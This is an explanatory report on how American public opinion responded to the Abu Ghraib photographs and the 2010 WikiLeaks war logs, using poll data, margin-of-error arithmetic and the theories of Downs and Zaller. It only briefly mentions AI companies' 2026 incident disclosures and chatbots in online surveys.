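# Public opinion after major surveillance and war leaks, from Abu Ghraib to the AI disclosures of 2026

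## The leaks, and what polls can show about them

A leak is the publication of secret material without the permission of the body that holds it. In three episodes since 2004, leaks revealed secret information about American wars and surveillance programs, and pollsters tracked the public's response to each. The polls bear on how many people notice when secret abuses or dangers are revealed, how long they keep paying attention, and whether they press for change. The same questions came up again in 2026, when AI companies published accounts of dangerous incidents involving their own systems. Those accounts are disclosures rather than leaks, because the companies decide what to publish.

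The first of these leaks became public on April 28, 2004, when the CBS program *60 Minutes II* broadcast pictures of American soldiers abusing and humiliating detainees at Abu Ghraib, a prison near Baghdad. Joseph Darby, a soldier, had given the pictures to Army investigators in January. Within days of the broadcast, *The New Yorker* described the Army's classified report on the abuse.

In 2010 the website WikiLeaks published military and diplomatic files that Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, had copied. In July it released more than 75,000 documents on the war in Afghanistan, and in October it released nearly 400,000 field reports from Iraq. In late November WikiLeaks and several newspapers began publishing documents from a set of about 250,000 State Department cables.

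The Snowden disclosures began on June 5, 2013, when *The Guardian* published a secret court order requiring the phone company Verizon to give the National Security Agency (NSA) its customers' call records. The next day, *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post* described PRISM, a program through which the agency obtained emails and other content from internet companies. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, named himself as the source that week, and news outlets kept publishing stories from the files long afterwards.

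### Four things called "public reaction"

News accounts of "the public's reaction" to a leak usually combine attention to the story, opinion of the program or war, opinion of the leaker, and the importance people give the issue. These can change independently. Someone may follow the story every day, approve of the program, want the leaker in prison, and vote based on gasoline prices.

Pollsters measure attention by asking people how closely they are following a story. For several years Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, ran a weekly telephone survey called the News Interest Index. Interviewers read about 1,000 adults a list of the week's stories and asked whether they had followed each one very closely, fairly closely, not too closely or not at all closely. News interest is the share who answer "very closely." The item they are asked about can be broader than the leak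 itself. In the survey behind Pew's *Mixed Reactions to Leak of Afghanistan Documents* (2010), it was "the current situation and events in Afghanistan," which covers the whole war. A separate question asked how much people had heard about the WikiLeaks release (a lot, a little or nothing at all). About as many people had heard of the release as had heard of Chelsea Clinton's wedding, but people can hear of a story without paying it much attention.

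Excess attention is attention to a subject above its level just before the leak, in percentage points. The half-life of attention is the time that excess takes to fall by half. If 20% of adults follow a war very closely before a leak and 32% do so the week after, the excess is 12 points, and the half-life is the time the figure takes to fall from 32% to 26%.

Pollsters measure opinion of the program or war by asking whether people approve of it, find it acceptable, or think the country made a mistake in starting it. They measure opinion of the leaker by asking whether the person did right or should face prosecution, or whether the leak itself served or harmed the public interest. When pollsters asked that last question about news leaks in general, Pew Research Center recorded a near-even split in both 1986 (43% "serves," 42% "harms") and 2007 (42% and 44%) among people who could say what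 a news leak was. One should therefore expect opinion to be roughly divided on a leak one knows nothing about.

Salience is how important people think an issue is compared with others. In its standard question, Gallup asks people to name the most important problem facing the country without giving them a list. People are much less likely to name an issue unprompted than to agree with a statement about it. A large majority may tell one pollster that surveillance needs new limits while almost nobody tells another that it is the country's main problem, and both results can be right.

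### Sampling error, wording and who answers

A poll of 1,000 people drawn purely at random has a margin of error of about 3 points either way. For a share near 50%, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 points. The 1.96 corresponds to a 95% confidence level. If the pollster repeated the survey 100 times, about 95 of the results would fall within that distance of the true figure. A change between two such polls is subject to error from both. The squares of independent errors add, so the margin for the difference is 3.1 × √2, or about 4.4 points. Chance alone could easily produce a drop in approval from 50% to 47%.

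Actual polls are less precise than this. Some kinds of people are harder to reach, so pollsters give their answers extra weight, and Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* explains that weighting widens the margin. The July 2010 News Interest Index had 1,003 respondents and a margin of 4.0 points, so the margin for a change between two such surveys is about 5.7 points. The margin was 7.5 points for the 255 Republicans in the survey and 7.0 for the 326 Democrats. Republican opinion would therefore have to move by more than 10 points between two such surveys before anyone could be confident that it had changed. Several polls in a row moving in the same direction are better evidence of a change than any two polls.

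This arithmetic doesn't cover wording effects, which are differences in results caused by how pollsters put the question rather than by a change of opinion. In July 2013 Pew read 2,002 adults different, randomly assigned descriptions of a government data collection program. Pew Research Center's *Government Surveillance* (2013) reports that 41% favored collecting data such as the time and number of calls "with court approval as part of anti-terrorism efforts." Only 16% favored collecting recordings of calls or the text of emails when the description mentioned neither courts nor terrorism. Mentioning court approval raised support by 12 points by itself, and mentioning terrorism raised it by 9. Opponents outnumbered supporters under every description. Yet in a separate Pew survey that month, 50% approved of the government's existing data collection and 44% disapproved. Pew attributes the difference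 to the experiment asking whether people *would* favor a program, while the other survey asked whether they approved of one already running.

The order of questions may matter as well. In June 2013, a Pew and *Washington Post* poll found that 56% considered NSA phone tracking acceptable, while CBS found that 58% disapproved and Gallup also found more disapproval than approval. iMediaEthics' *Why 3 Polls on NSA Snooping Produce Wildly Contradictory Results* attributes the difference to the preceding questions. Pew had just asked people to choose between investigating terrorist threats and protecting privacy, and CBS had just asked whether they worried about losing privacy. Gallup used no such lead-in, so iMediaEthics takes its result as a sign that Pew's question order had tilted the answers. That is plausible, but nobody split a sample to test it, and only Pew's question mentioned court orders,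 a detail that changed answers considerably in the July experiment. These differences are a reason to compare results only when the question is the same, but Lincoln Daily News (2013) reported two months after the first Snowden stories that very few pollsters had repeated their basic question word for word.

A poll's accuracy also depends on who answers. A probability-based panel recruits people at random, now usually from a list of home addresses, and surveys them online. An opt-in panel takes people who sign up, often through advertisements or for rewards. In 2021, Pew Research Center gave the same questionnaire to three panels of each kind and checked the answers against 28 benchmarks, mostly from government surveys and records. The average error was 2.6 percentage points for the probability panels and 5.8 for the opt-in panels, according to *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as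 probability-based panels*. Much of the opt-in error came from people who answered "yes" to nearly everything. Among adults under 30, the opt-in error averaged 11.2 points.

Researchers disagree about whether chatbots are filling in online surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in a reply to one warning that it overstates the problem, and Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) covers a study that found no sign of it yet. Employees of Prolific, a firm that supplies online respondents, were involved in both the reply and the study, so the findings call for some caution. A steady bias distorts a trend less than it distorts a single figure, provided the pollster keeps using the same panel.

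### Why before and after is not enough

If support for a war falls by eight points between identically worded polls in March and May, a leak in April may have had nothing to do with the drop. The Abu Ghraib photographs appeared at the end of a month of heavy fighting in Falluja, so polls taken before and after that month cannot show how much of any change in opinion came from the photographs and how much from the casualties.

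The 2010 News Interest Index shows the same difficulty with attention. Pew Research Center reported that close interest in Afghanistan "spiked" after the WikiLeaks release, from 22% in mid-July to 34% at the end of the month. But over the same two weeks, interest in the congressional elections also rose by 12 points and interest in the economy by 14, though WikiLeaks had published nothing about either. Perhaps there was more news about all three subjects, or perhaps the later sample contained more people who follow the news. The leak may well have raised interest in Afghanistan, but those two surveys cannot show that it accounted for the 12-point rise.

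Poll results can shift when different people respond, even if no one has changed their mind. *Opinion Change or Differential Turnout* (2023) examines this problem in an online city budget consultation in Austin, Texas, where answers about the police shifted after the murder of George Floyd. Residents might have changed their views, or the murder might have prompted different residents to respond. The surest way to tell is to interview the same people before and after an event.

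Better evidence about a leak's effect would come from asking an identically worded question several times before publication as well as after, so that any existing trend is visible. It would also include a comparison, either with opinion on a subject the leak did not touch or with people who had little chance of hearing about it. Daily data from web searches, page views or interviews spread over many days can show whether a change came on the day of publication or a week earlier. If a leak is published during a survey's fieldwork, a researcher can compare the people interviewed just before with those interviewed just after, although this shows little about how long any effect lasts.

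Comparisons across decades also need to account for Americans following the news less than they did. Pew Research Center's *Americans are following the news less closely than they used to* reports that 36% followed it all or most of the time in August 2025, down from 51% in 2016. A story in 2026 could draw a smaller audience than one in 2013 without mattering less to the people who saw it.

### Downs on why attention fades

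The economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, gave the best-known account of how public attention comes and goes. Downs called it the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages:

1. Before the public notices, a bad condition exists and some experts or interest groups are already alarmed. Conditions are often worse at this point than they will be once everyone is talking about them.
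2. A dramatic event brings alarm, together with confidence that society can fix the problem fairly quickly.
3. People gradually realize that a solution would cost a great deal, and that part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit many of them.
4. Interest declines. Some people grow discouraged, some find the subject threatening and put it out of mind, some are bored, and by then another issue is usually entering its own alarm stage.
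5. The issue settles into a long twilight of slight attention and occasional revivals.

In the last stage, agencies and programs created during the alarm tend to remain, and Downs thought a problem that had been through the cycle would keep a higher average level of attention than one the public had never discovered. The theory therefore implies that attention rises fast, falls, and levels off somewhere above where it began.

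Downs thought that only some problems go through the cycle. The likely ones hurt a minority (usually under 15% of the population), arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and do not stay exciting for long. Secret surveillance fits this description rather well because few people can point to any harm they have suffered, and many believe the program protects them. Abu Ghraib fits less well because there were pictures of the abuse. Attention can last for months when a problem stays visible. In every News Interest Index reading from mid-May to the end of July 2010, between 43% and 59% of adults followed the Gulf of Mexico oil leak very closely.

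Downs was writing about domestic problems, so applying his cycle to prisons in Iraq or embassy cables extends it beyond its original subject. Critics have also objected that the cycle neglects how linked issues can revive one another and how new institutions can sustain attention. If attention to a leak stayed high after the first alarm without any new event, that would be evidence against his cycle.

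### Zaller on party cues

While Downs explains how long people pay attention to an issue, the political scientist John Zaller tried to explain what they tell pollsters about it in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In his account, most people have no fixed view on most issues. They *receive* messages from politicians and the media, and those who follow politics receive more. They *accept* or reject these messages according to their existing loyalties, but only if they know enough to recognize which side a message comes from. When a pollster calls, they *sample* from the considerations that come most readily to mind and form an answer on the spot. Sampling would also explain why mentioning courts or terrorism can shift so many answers.

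If the leaders of both parties defend a secret program, Zaller's model implies that well-informed supporters of both parties will mostly defend it too. If the leaders split, the best-informed partisans should divide first and furthest. This is partisan sorting, in which the two parties' supporters move apart on an issue where they had agreed. If the leaders trade positions, their followers should too. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, gives an example from the political scientist Michael Tesler. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the budget deficit a very important problem under George W. Bush, but Republicans were more likely to under Barack Obama. The gap was widest among the best informed, so ignorance is unlikely to explain the switch. For surveillance, a change of sides means that the two parties' supporters trade positions in the same way when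 the presidency changes hands.

Research on wars suggests something similar. Good Authority's *Public opinion dynamics during wartime* describes a 2007 article in which Adam Berinsky, using data from World War II and the Iraq war, found that disagreement among political leaders undermines support for a war. He found little evidence that citizens weigh the costs and benefits on their own. If that holds for leaks, the content of the documents should affect public opinion less than whether prominent politicians openly disagree about them.

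Zaller has since withdrawn part of the argument of the 1992 book, which traced new party positions to experts, and now gives that role mainly to interest groups and activists. Politicians also avoid positions they expect voters to punish, so studies of the cues they did give will exaggerate their power to lead. Gabriel Lenz showed that partisans adopt their leaders' positions but give them little weight when they vote. As Zaller puts it, "They parrot the party line, but do not vote it." A majority in a poll may therefore put very little pressure on anyone.

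### A yardstick for sustained public pressure

In this report, public pressure is sustained if, for at least six months after a leak, attention to the subject stays above its earlier level, a majority wants action, and the issue ranks high enough to affect votes. This definition was made for comparing these cases and does not come from a pollster or scholar. The six-month minimum is a judgment.

A window of a few weeks would cover only Downs's alarm stage, which almost any dramatic leak can produce. Six months is long enough for the drawbacks of a remedy to become clear, for competing stories to emerge, for Congress to hold hearings and draft a bill, and for pollsters to repeat a question. Over several years, elections, attacks and new wars would overwhelm any effect the leak had.

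The conditions are needed together because each is weak alone. People follow many stories closely without wanting anything from the government. They also tell pollsters they want action on matters they otherwise never think about, and Lenz's result gives politicians reason to discount such answers. High salience without a majority may mean only that the country is arguing over the issue.

Whether an issue ranks high enough to affect votes is the hardest of these to measure. A low place on Gallup's list is a reasonable sign that it does not, but Zaller stresses that small groups with intense views on a single issue can punish a party over it, and that politicians sometimes act on opinions that polls have not picked up. Gallup's list would miss both effects. A leak can also change policy without ranking that high. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), a test of Downs's theory, found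 that government activity on an issue peaks when public concern does or just afterwards, so officials may already have acted by the time most people stop paying attention.

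## The Abu Ghraib photographs and opinion of the Iraq war and torture, 2004 to 2014

Most Americans had seen the Abu Ghraib photographs within two weeks of the first broadcast. Pew Research Center's *Iraq Prison Scandal Hits Home, But Most Reject Troop Pullout* (2004) found that 76% of 1,203 adults interviewed between May 5 and 9, 2004, said they had seen some of them. A month earlier, 55% had seen pictures or video of the attacks around Falluja that killed four American contractors. Republicans (79%) were about as likely as Democrats (76%) to have seen the prison photographs.

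The photographs reached many people who knew little else about the story. Only 58% of adults had heard "a lot" about the mistreatment, so at least 18% had seen the photographs but heard little or nothing more. Among women under 50, 69% had seen them and 48% had heard a lot. A photograph on television takes a few seconds to see and is hard to dispute, so it can reach people who would not work through a written report or trust its author. Pollsters that May mostly asked how far the abuse had spread and who was responsible, and rarely asked whether it had happened.

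Reports of abuse can still spread without such pictures. Accounts of the mistreatment of prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, the American military prison in Cuba, had come out mostly in words, yet 49% of adults had heard a lot about it in June 2005, according to Pew Research Center's *Iraq News Increases Calls For Troop Withdrawal* (2005).

Interest in the abuse story was high but not exceptional. In the ABC News/Washington Post (2004) poll on the abuse, taken on May 5 and 6, 36% were following the story very closely. Gallup found 41% a few days later, and CBS found 42% on May 11. Pew Research Center's *Public Support For War Resilient* (2004) reported 34% for June 3–13, behind gasoline prices (58%) and the death of former president Ronald Reagan (40%). Almost nobody had been following the story before the broadcast, so nearly all of this was excess attention, and much less than half of it had gone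 after a month.

Interest in the war as a whole fell sooner. The share of the public following news from Iraq very closely rose from 47% in mid-March, before the worst of that spring's fighting, to 54% in April, then fell to 39% in June. It never went above 48% over the following year, so the photographs did not lastingly increase public attention to Iraq.

### The drop in May 2004

Opinion of the war and the country worsened in early May. In a Pew Research Center poll of 1,800 adults from May 3 to 9, 33% were satisfied with the way things were going in the country, the lowest share in eight years. 44% approved of President Bush's performance and 48% disapproved. For the first time, a majority (51%) thought the war was going badly. Gallup (2004) found that the share who thought the war had been "worth it" fell from 50% on May 2–4 to 44% on May 7–9. The Los Angeles Times' *Confidence in Bush,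 Iraq War Is Sinking, Polls Show* reported that 54% in the second poll said it had not been worthwhile, the most Gallup had yet recorded.

Even so, 53% of respondents in the Pew survey wanted to keep troops in Iraq until it had a stable government, while 42% wanted to bring them home as soon as possible. Some people who thought the war was a mistake still wanted troops to stay. College graduates split evenly on whether the invasion had been right, at 48% each, but favored keeping troops there by two to one.

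A smaller poll seems to contradict this. In CBS News' *Poll* (2004), taken on May 11, 55% said American troops should turn control over to Iraqis as soon as possible even if the country was not stable, and 38% wanted them to stay as long as it took. Two weeks earlier, each answer had drawn 46%. CBS interviewed only 448 people, and handing control to Iraqis may have sounded more attractive than pulling out before a government was in place. In late April, Pew had already found a 13-point lead for staying, while CBS found a tie. Wording probably explains much of the difference between the two pollsters, but it cannot explain the nine-point rise on CBS's own question, which is larger than sampling error would normally produce.

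### Photographs or fighting?

Besides the April fighting, the beheading of Nicholas Berg, an American civilian, could also have moved opinion in the same weeks as the photographs. His captors' video of the killing appeared on May 11. It cannot explain the Pew and Gallup results, because both pollsters had finished interviewing by May 9. CBS News began its poll just after the first reports of the beheading, so its figures combine the effects of the beheading and the photographs.

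Separating the photographs' effect on opinion from that of the fighting requires polls taken after weeks of combat but before the April 28 broadcast. Pew Research Center's *Bush Ratings Rise Even As Iraq Concerns Continue* (2004) reports one such poll, of 1,000 respondents, conducted from April 21 to 25. The poll repeated questions from the first days of April, and Pew asked them again in May and June. The table gives the percentages.

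| Question | April 1–4 | April 21–25 | May 3–9 | June 3–13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve / disapprove of Bush | 43 / 47 | 48 / 43 | 44 / 48 | 48 / 43 |
| War going well / not well | 57 / 39 | 55 / 41 | 46 / 51 | 57 / 39 |
| Right / wrong decision to use force | 57 / 35 | 54 / 37 | 51 / 42 | 55 / 38 |
| Keep troops in Iraq / bring them home | 50 / 44 | 53 / 40 | 53 / 42 | 51 / 44 |

Three weeks of heavy fighting had barely changed these answers, and Bush's approval had risen. Then, between late April and early May, the share who thought the war was going well fell by nine points. The margin of error for a change between those two surveys is about 4.3 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Bush's approval fell four points and the share calling the war the right decision fell three, both within the margin. Support for keeping troops in Iraq did not change.

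On this evidence, the photographs damaged confidence in how the war was going and left most other opinions roughly unchanged. But a second poll taken before the broadcast found that support for the war had already fallen. CBS News (2004) interviewed 1,042 adults with *The New York Times* from April 23 to 27, and 47% thought the invasion had been "the right thing", down from 58% a month earlier. On May 11, after the photographs had been widely seen, the share was 49%. By CBS's measure, the fighting had reduced support for the war before the public saw the photographs, which did not reduce it further. The two pollsters disagree about April, but neither found that the photographs persuaded many people that the invasion was wrong.

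Approval of Bush's handling of the economy, a subject unrelated to the photographs, fell too. Between Gallup's polls of April 16–18 and May 2–4, his approval fell from 48% to 42% on Iraq, from 60% to 52% on terrorism, and from 46% to 41% on the economy (Gallup, 2004). In the CBS polls, approval on the economy dropped five points between late April and May 11, while approval on Iraq dropped only two. The scandal may have led people to rate Bush lower on everything. Gallup leaned toward this explanation, concluding that the scandal was hurting Bush in a "general, indirect fashion," since few people blamed him personally. Or worries about jobs and gasoline prices may have been lowering his ratings anyway, in which case part of the fall on Iraq had nothing to do with Abu Ghraib.

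Pollsters interpreted the month's polls differently. Andrew Kohut, Pew's director, told the Los Angeles Times that the pictures had clearly had "a big impact on public opinion," and the paper contrasted them with the violence in Falluja, which had not seemed to hurt Bush's overall ratings. Gallup saw a gradual erosion that had begun in January, with the scandal as one significant cause. Kohut's interpretation fits the sudden fall in ratings of how the war was going, while Gallup's better fits the trend in presidential approval. In Pew's May survey, people who approved of Bush were about as likely to have seen the pictures (76%) as people who disapproved (78%), so seeing them was not in itself associated with disapproving of him.

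The sharpest fall was brief, and by mid-June 57% thought the war was going well, as many as in early April. Reagan's death on June 5 makes some of the recovery hard to interpret, because Bush's approval was still 44% in interviews before that date and 50% in interviews after it. Pew Research Center did not publish the same before-and-after breakdown for the war questions. It found that attention to Iraq had declined even before Reagan's death dominated the news, and suggested that people were becoming hardened to events there.

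### Less patience with the story, more blame for commanders

Complaints about the coverage started early. In Pew's interviews of May 5–9, 36% thought the press was giving the abuse too much attention and 17% too little. Half of Republicans said too much, compared with 26% of Democrats. When CBS asked about the time the media spent on the story, 49% said "too much" on May 11 and 61% on May 20–23. By then, 76% of Republicans and 52% of Democrats held this view, according to Roll Call's *Prison Scandal*. On May 11, 51% thought the media had been right to release the photographs, but 57% did not want them to release the rest.

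A growing share of people also told Pew that those they knew were becoming less emotionally involved in the news from Iraq. In May 2004, 26% said less involved and 33% said more involved. In June the figures were 35% and 23%, and a year later they were 44% and 15%.

Meanwhile, opinion of the abuse itself grew harsher, though most people still thought only a few soldiers were responsible. On May 11, 65% told CBS that the behavior was limited to the soldiers involved and 27% that it was widespread. By May 20–23, the split was 59% to 34%. Rasmussen Reports' *44% Say Iraqi Prison Abuse Isolated Event* reported that the share of voters calling the abuse fairly widespread rose from 29% to 36% over two weeks.

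Opinion shifted more on whether the soldiers had followed orders. In the University of Pennsylvania's National Annenberg Election Survey of May 6–9, 47% thought the soldiers had acted on their own and 31% thought they had followed orders. Two weeks later, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, reported that 30% thought they had acted alone and 48% thought they had followed orders. In late May, *The Washington Post* and ABC found that 54% thought the soldiers had followed orders. Between the two *Post*-ABC polls that month, approval of Bush's handling of the abuse fell from 48% to 36%, and disapproval rose from 35% to 57%. As people learned more about the case, they grew more critical of those in charge but wanted to hear less about it.

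Most Americans wanted people punished for the abuse. In the early May ABC/*Post* poll, 66% thought the soldiers should face criminal charges and 54% wanted the military to punish higher-ranking officers for allowing a breakdown in discipline. Far fewer wanted Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, to resign or be removed, from 20% in that poll to 37% in the CBS poll of May 11. The parties divided most plainly on this question, with 57% of Democrats and 13% of Republicans wanting him to go. In the Annenberg survey, 70% of Democrats thought the Pentagon had tried to cover up the abuse, twice the share of Republicans.

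Republicans and Democrats were growing further apart on the war before the photographs appeared. In May 2003, 90% of Republicans and 60% of Democrats thought the invasion had been the right decision, a gap of 30 points. The gap had grown to 44 points by January 2004 and 50 points by that May. Roughly two-thirds of the growth had occurred by January, and some of the rest may also have come before the photographs did. Democrats were already turning against the war, and the scandal gave them another reason to oppose it.

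A year later, in June 2005, 54% of Americans still told Pew that the reported abuses at Guantánamo were isolated incidents, while 34% saw a wider pattern. Only 14% of Republicans saw a pattern, compared with 45% of Democrats. Liberal Democrats saw one by about two to one, but a narrow majority of conservative and moderate Democrats did not.

### The 2004 election and the slower decline

The scandal broke six months before a presidential election, so it could have affected votes. In Pew's May survey, the Democrat John Kerry led Bush by 50% to 45% among registered voters. By mid-June Bush was ahead by 48% to 46%. When Pew asked voters that month which issue they most wanted the candidates to discuss, without offering a list, 29% named the economy and 20% named Iraq. Prisoner abuse did not appear among the leading answers. Iraq had already become more prominent before the photographs came out.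 In the CBS poll that ended on April 27, 21% named it as the issue they most wanted to hear about, up from 11% a month earlier.

In early June, the Los Angeles Times' *Going to War Not Worth It, More Voters Say* reported that 41% of registered voters approved of Bush's handling of the Abu Ghraib scandal and 37% disapproved. This was a large change from the ABC/*Post* result two weeks earlier, and the different wording and the restriction to registered voters probably explain some of it. In August, Gallup (2004) found the country almost evenly divided on whether the war had been worth it, 49% to 48%, so support on that question had recovered most of what it lost in May. Bush won in November with just under 51% of the vote. The scandal may have lost him some votes in a close election, but not enough to change the result.

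Calls for withdrawal grew after the election. The share who wanted to bring the troops home as soon as possible rose from 36% in October 2004 to 42% in February 2005 and 46% in June. Pew Research Center attributed this to a "steady drip of negative news" and awareness of American deaths, which had passed 1,700. Some of the increase reversed a dip during the campaign, since 43% already wanted the troops home in July 2004, when Pew first used the later wording of the question.

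Pew had some evidence for its explanation. In both April 2004 and June 2005, just over half of the public could place the number of deaths in the right range, even though the toll had moved from one range to the next between the two polls. More people now expected Iraq to become "another Vietnam" (35%, up from 29% a year before), and nearly all of the increase was among those who followed news from Iraq very closely. These results are consistent with bad news changing minds, but they do not prove it. Berinsky's work on wartime opinion found little sign that citizens weigh casualties on their own, and Democratic politicians were also becoming more critical of the war at the time.

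By mid-2005, support for the war had gradually fallen below its level during the scandal. The share who called the invasion the right decision was 51% in May 2004, at the height of the scandal, and 47% in June 2005. In a Gallup poll that ended on May 1, 2005, 57% said the war had not been worth it, which Carroll described as the most negative result Gallup had recorded, three points worse than the low during the scandal. Only the share who thought the war was going well stayed above its May 2004 level, at 50% in June 2005.

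These polls show no lasting effect of the photographs on opinion of the war. The drop most plausibly caused by the photographs disappeared within about five weeks, and the later decline followed a year of casualties and bad news. The photographs may still have made some people more ready to believe the worst when later news arrived.

### Whether torture can be justified

Americans became more accepting of torture in the seven years after the photographs appeared. In July 2004 Pew first asked whether the use of torture "to gain important information from suspected terrorists" could be justified. Global Issues' *U.S.: Poll Tracks Shifts in Public Attitudes Since 9/11* (2011) reports that 43% said often or sometimes and 53% said rarely or never. Pew Research Center's *Public Remains Divided Over Use of Torture* (2009) put the figures at 49% and 47% in an April 2009 survey of 742 adults. By late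 2009, 54% said torture was often (19%) or sometimes (35%) justified, the first majority in more than five years of asking, as Common Dreams (2009) quoted Pew. In August 2011 the figures were 53% and 42%, a reversal of the first result, as Pew Research Center later pointed out.

Pew first asked the question ten weeks after the broadcast, so there is no earlier reading to show whether the photographs temporarily made people less willing to accept torture. If they did, the 43% of July 2004 was unusually low, and some of the later rise was a return to normal. Either way, the scandal did not produce a lasting increase in opposition.

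This may be partly because few people thought of Abu Ghraib when a pollster mentioned torture. In late May 2004, 60% told ABC and the *Post* that what had happened at the prison was abuse but not torture, and only 29% called it torture. That month, 81% told CBS that it was not justified. But the photographs showed guards humiliating prisoners, with no sign that anyone was gaining information by it, while Pew asked about torture to extract important information from terrorists. Someone could consistently condemn the guards and still answer "sometimes" to Pew.

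Global Issues reports that just after the attacks of September 11, 2001, 55% of Americans thought it would be necessary to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism, but by 2011 only 40% did. Americans had become more protective of their own freedoms while also becoming more tolerant of the torture of suspected terrorists, perhaps because they did not expect to be tortured themselves.

Democrats changed more than the country as a whole during 2009. The share of Democrats who thought torture was often or sometimes justified rose from 29% in February to 47% in November, according to Pew figures quoted by Daily Kos (2009), a liberal site. An 18-point change is probably real, even with the larger margin of error for one party's supporters. It does not fit the usual pattern of partisans following their leaders, because Barack Obama had banned the CIA's harsh methods on taking office in January.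 Many Democrats may have treated the question as a verdict on the president under Bush, then answered it on other grounds once he had left. The parties remained far apart, with 38% of Democrats and 14% of Republicans saying in April 2009 that torture was never justified, according to UPI (2009).

In December 2014 the Senate Intelligence Committee published a long summary of its investigation into the CIA's detention and interrogation program. This was an official release rather than a leak. The summary described waterboarding and other methods in detail and concluded that they were not an effective way to get information. Pew then asked whether the CIA's interrogation methods after September 11 had been justified, and 51% said yes while 29% said no, according to Hot Air's *Pew poll* (2014). The public was about evenly split on the committee's decision to publish, with 41% calling it right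 and 43% wrong, according to Business Insider's *A Surprisingly Large Number Of Americans Think Torture Is Justified*.

Hot Air, a conservative blog, conceded that the wording may have helped the CIA, since the question mentioned September 11 and used the word "interrogation" instead of "torture". But when YouGov, an online pollster, asked about "torture" that month without mentioning September 11, 48% still said it was at least sometimes justified, and 42% said it was rarely or never justified. The milder wording therefore probably widened the lead for the CIA's methods without creating it. These were judgments of particular methods, so they are weak evidence of general trust in the CIA.

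People who followed news of the report closely were considerably more likely than others to call the methods justified. This does not show that learning the details made people approve. Supporters of the program may have followed the controversy more closely, and they would have heard former officials defending it. Aaron Blake of *The Washington Post*, quoted by Business Insider, explained the overall result more simply by saying that most Americans think torture works. The Senate report had argued at length that it did not, but evidently many people either never heard that argument or did not believe it.

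Mic's *The Sad Truth About How Americans Think About Torture, in Three Charts* reports that 38% of Democrats and 11% of Republicans in the 2014 YouGov poll said torture was never justified. These figures were almost the same as Pew's in April 2009. YouGov also asked about nine specific methods. Democrats tended to call all nine unacceptable, while Republicans tended to reject only rectal feeding and accept the rest.

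## The WikiLeaks war logs and diplomatic cables, 2010

The files that WikiLeaks published in July, October and November 2010 consisted almost entirely of text. In the week after the Afghan logs appeared, 37% of adults told Pew Research Center they had heard a lot about the release, and 27% had heard nothing at all. By comparison, 58% had heard a lot about the mistreatment of Iraqi prisoners in May 2004.

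Pew Research Center's *Afghanistan Tops the News* (2010) found that the war in Afghanistan and the leaked logs together took up 19% of the space and airtime at 52 news outlets in the week of July 26, more than any other subject. The leak alone accounted for 13%. Pew's surveys showed that the public was more interested in the Gulf of Mexico oil spill. That week, 57% of respondents followed the spill very closely, and 39% named it as the story they had followed most closely. For Afghanistan, the figures were 34% and 11%.

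The 34% was the highest reading for Afghanistan since December 2009. Pew compared it with 22% "the previous week," but its table of past results dates the 22% to July 15–18, so the rise took up to two weeks. Interest had also risen a month earlier, from 21% in mid-June to 29% at the start of July, after President Obama dismissed General Stanley McChrystal, the commander in Afghanistan, over comments in *Rolling Stone*. That rise was 8 points, compared with 12 after the release of 75,000 secret documents.

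### Working out the half-life

In its next survey, Pew Research Center asked about Iraq instead of Afghanistan (*News Interest Index August 5-8, 2010 Omnibus Final Topline*, 2010), and it did not ask about Afghanistan again until September. The table uses the series of results in Pew's *Tax Cut Deal Captures Public and Media Attention* (2010).

| Survey dates, 2010 | Followed Afghanistan very closely (%) | Excess over 22% (points) |
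|---|---|---|
| July 15–18 | 22 | 0 |
| July 29–August 1 | 34 | 12 |
| September 9–12 | 30 | 8 |
| September 23–26 | 29 | 7 |
| September 30–October 3 | 23 | 1 |
| October 7–10 | 21 | −1 |
| October 21–24 | 21 | −1 |
| November 18–21 | 27 | 5 |
| December 9–12 | 24 | 2 |

The excess at the end of July was 34 − 22 = 12 points, so the half-life is the time the share took to fall to 22 + 6 = 28%. The share was 29% eight weeks after the late-July survey and 23% a week later. If it fell evenly between those two surveys, it reached 28% about a sixth of the way through the ninth week, so the half-life was just over eight weeks.

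That is probably much too long, because other events kept interest up in September. The 30% figure came in the week of the September 11 anniversary, when a third of adults were also following a threatened burning of the Koran very closely (Pew Research Center, 2010). In Pew's survey of September 23–26, 13% named Afghanistan as the story they had followed most closely, more than in the week of the leak itself.

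If the excess is instead assumed to shrink by the same proportion every week, its half-life is t × ln 2 ÷ ln(E₀ ÷ E), where E₀ is the starting excess and E is the excess after t weeks. The September 9–12 reading gives a half-life of 6 × 0.693 ÷ ln(12 ÷ 8), or about ten weeks. The reading that began on September 30 gives 9 × 0.693 ÷ ln(12 ÷ 1), or two and a half weeks. The estimate is of little use because it varies fourfold with the choice of survey.

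The initial 12-point rise in interest in Afghanistan is also questionable, because interest in unrelated subjects rose about as much in the same survey. Close interest in the economy fell back by 12 points the following week, and interest in Afghanistan would probably have dropped too if Pew had asked about it.

The war's share of news coverage fell from 19% to 3% in one week, according to Pew Research Center's *A Tough Economy and a Plugged Leak Top the News* (2010), returning to its average for the first five months of the year. But the public doesn't necessarily lose interest when the press does. The Benton Institute's *Press Coverage and Public Interest* describes Pew's review of 2010, which found that people generally stayed interested in major breaking stories considerably longer than news organizations did. Those stories were much bigger than the logs, so the same may not hold here.

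The half-life of public attention to the Afghan logs was probably between a few days and eight weeks, far short of six months. By early October, interest in the war had returned to its June level. It rose to 27% in November, a change slightly larger than the margin of error, but that was almost four months after the leak, and by mid-December it had fallen to 24%.

WikiLeaks released the Iraq logs, nearly 400,000 reports, on Friday, October 22, and they accounted for 2% of that week's news coverage. The following week's survey, Pew Research Center's *News Interest Index October 28-November 1, 2010 Omnibus Final Topline* (2010), included questions about the World Series and a tsunami in Indonesia but none about Iraq or WikiLeaks. Pew chose its questions from the most heavily covered stories, so the omission suggests that the logs had made little impression on the press in the days before the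 congressional elections.

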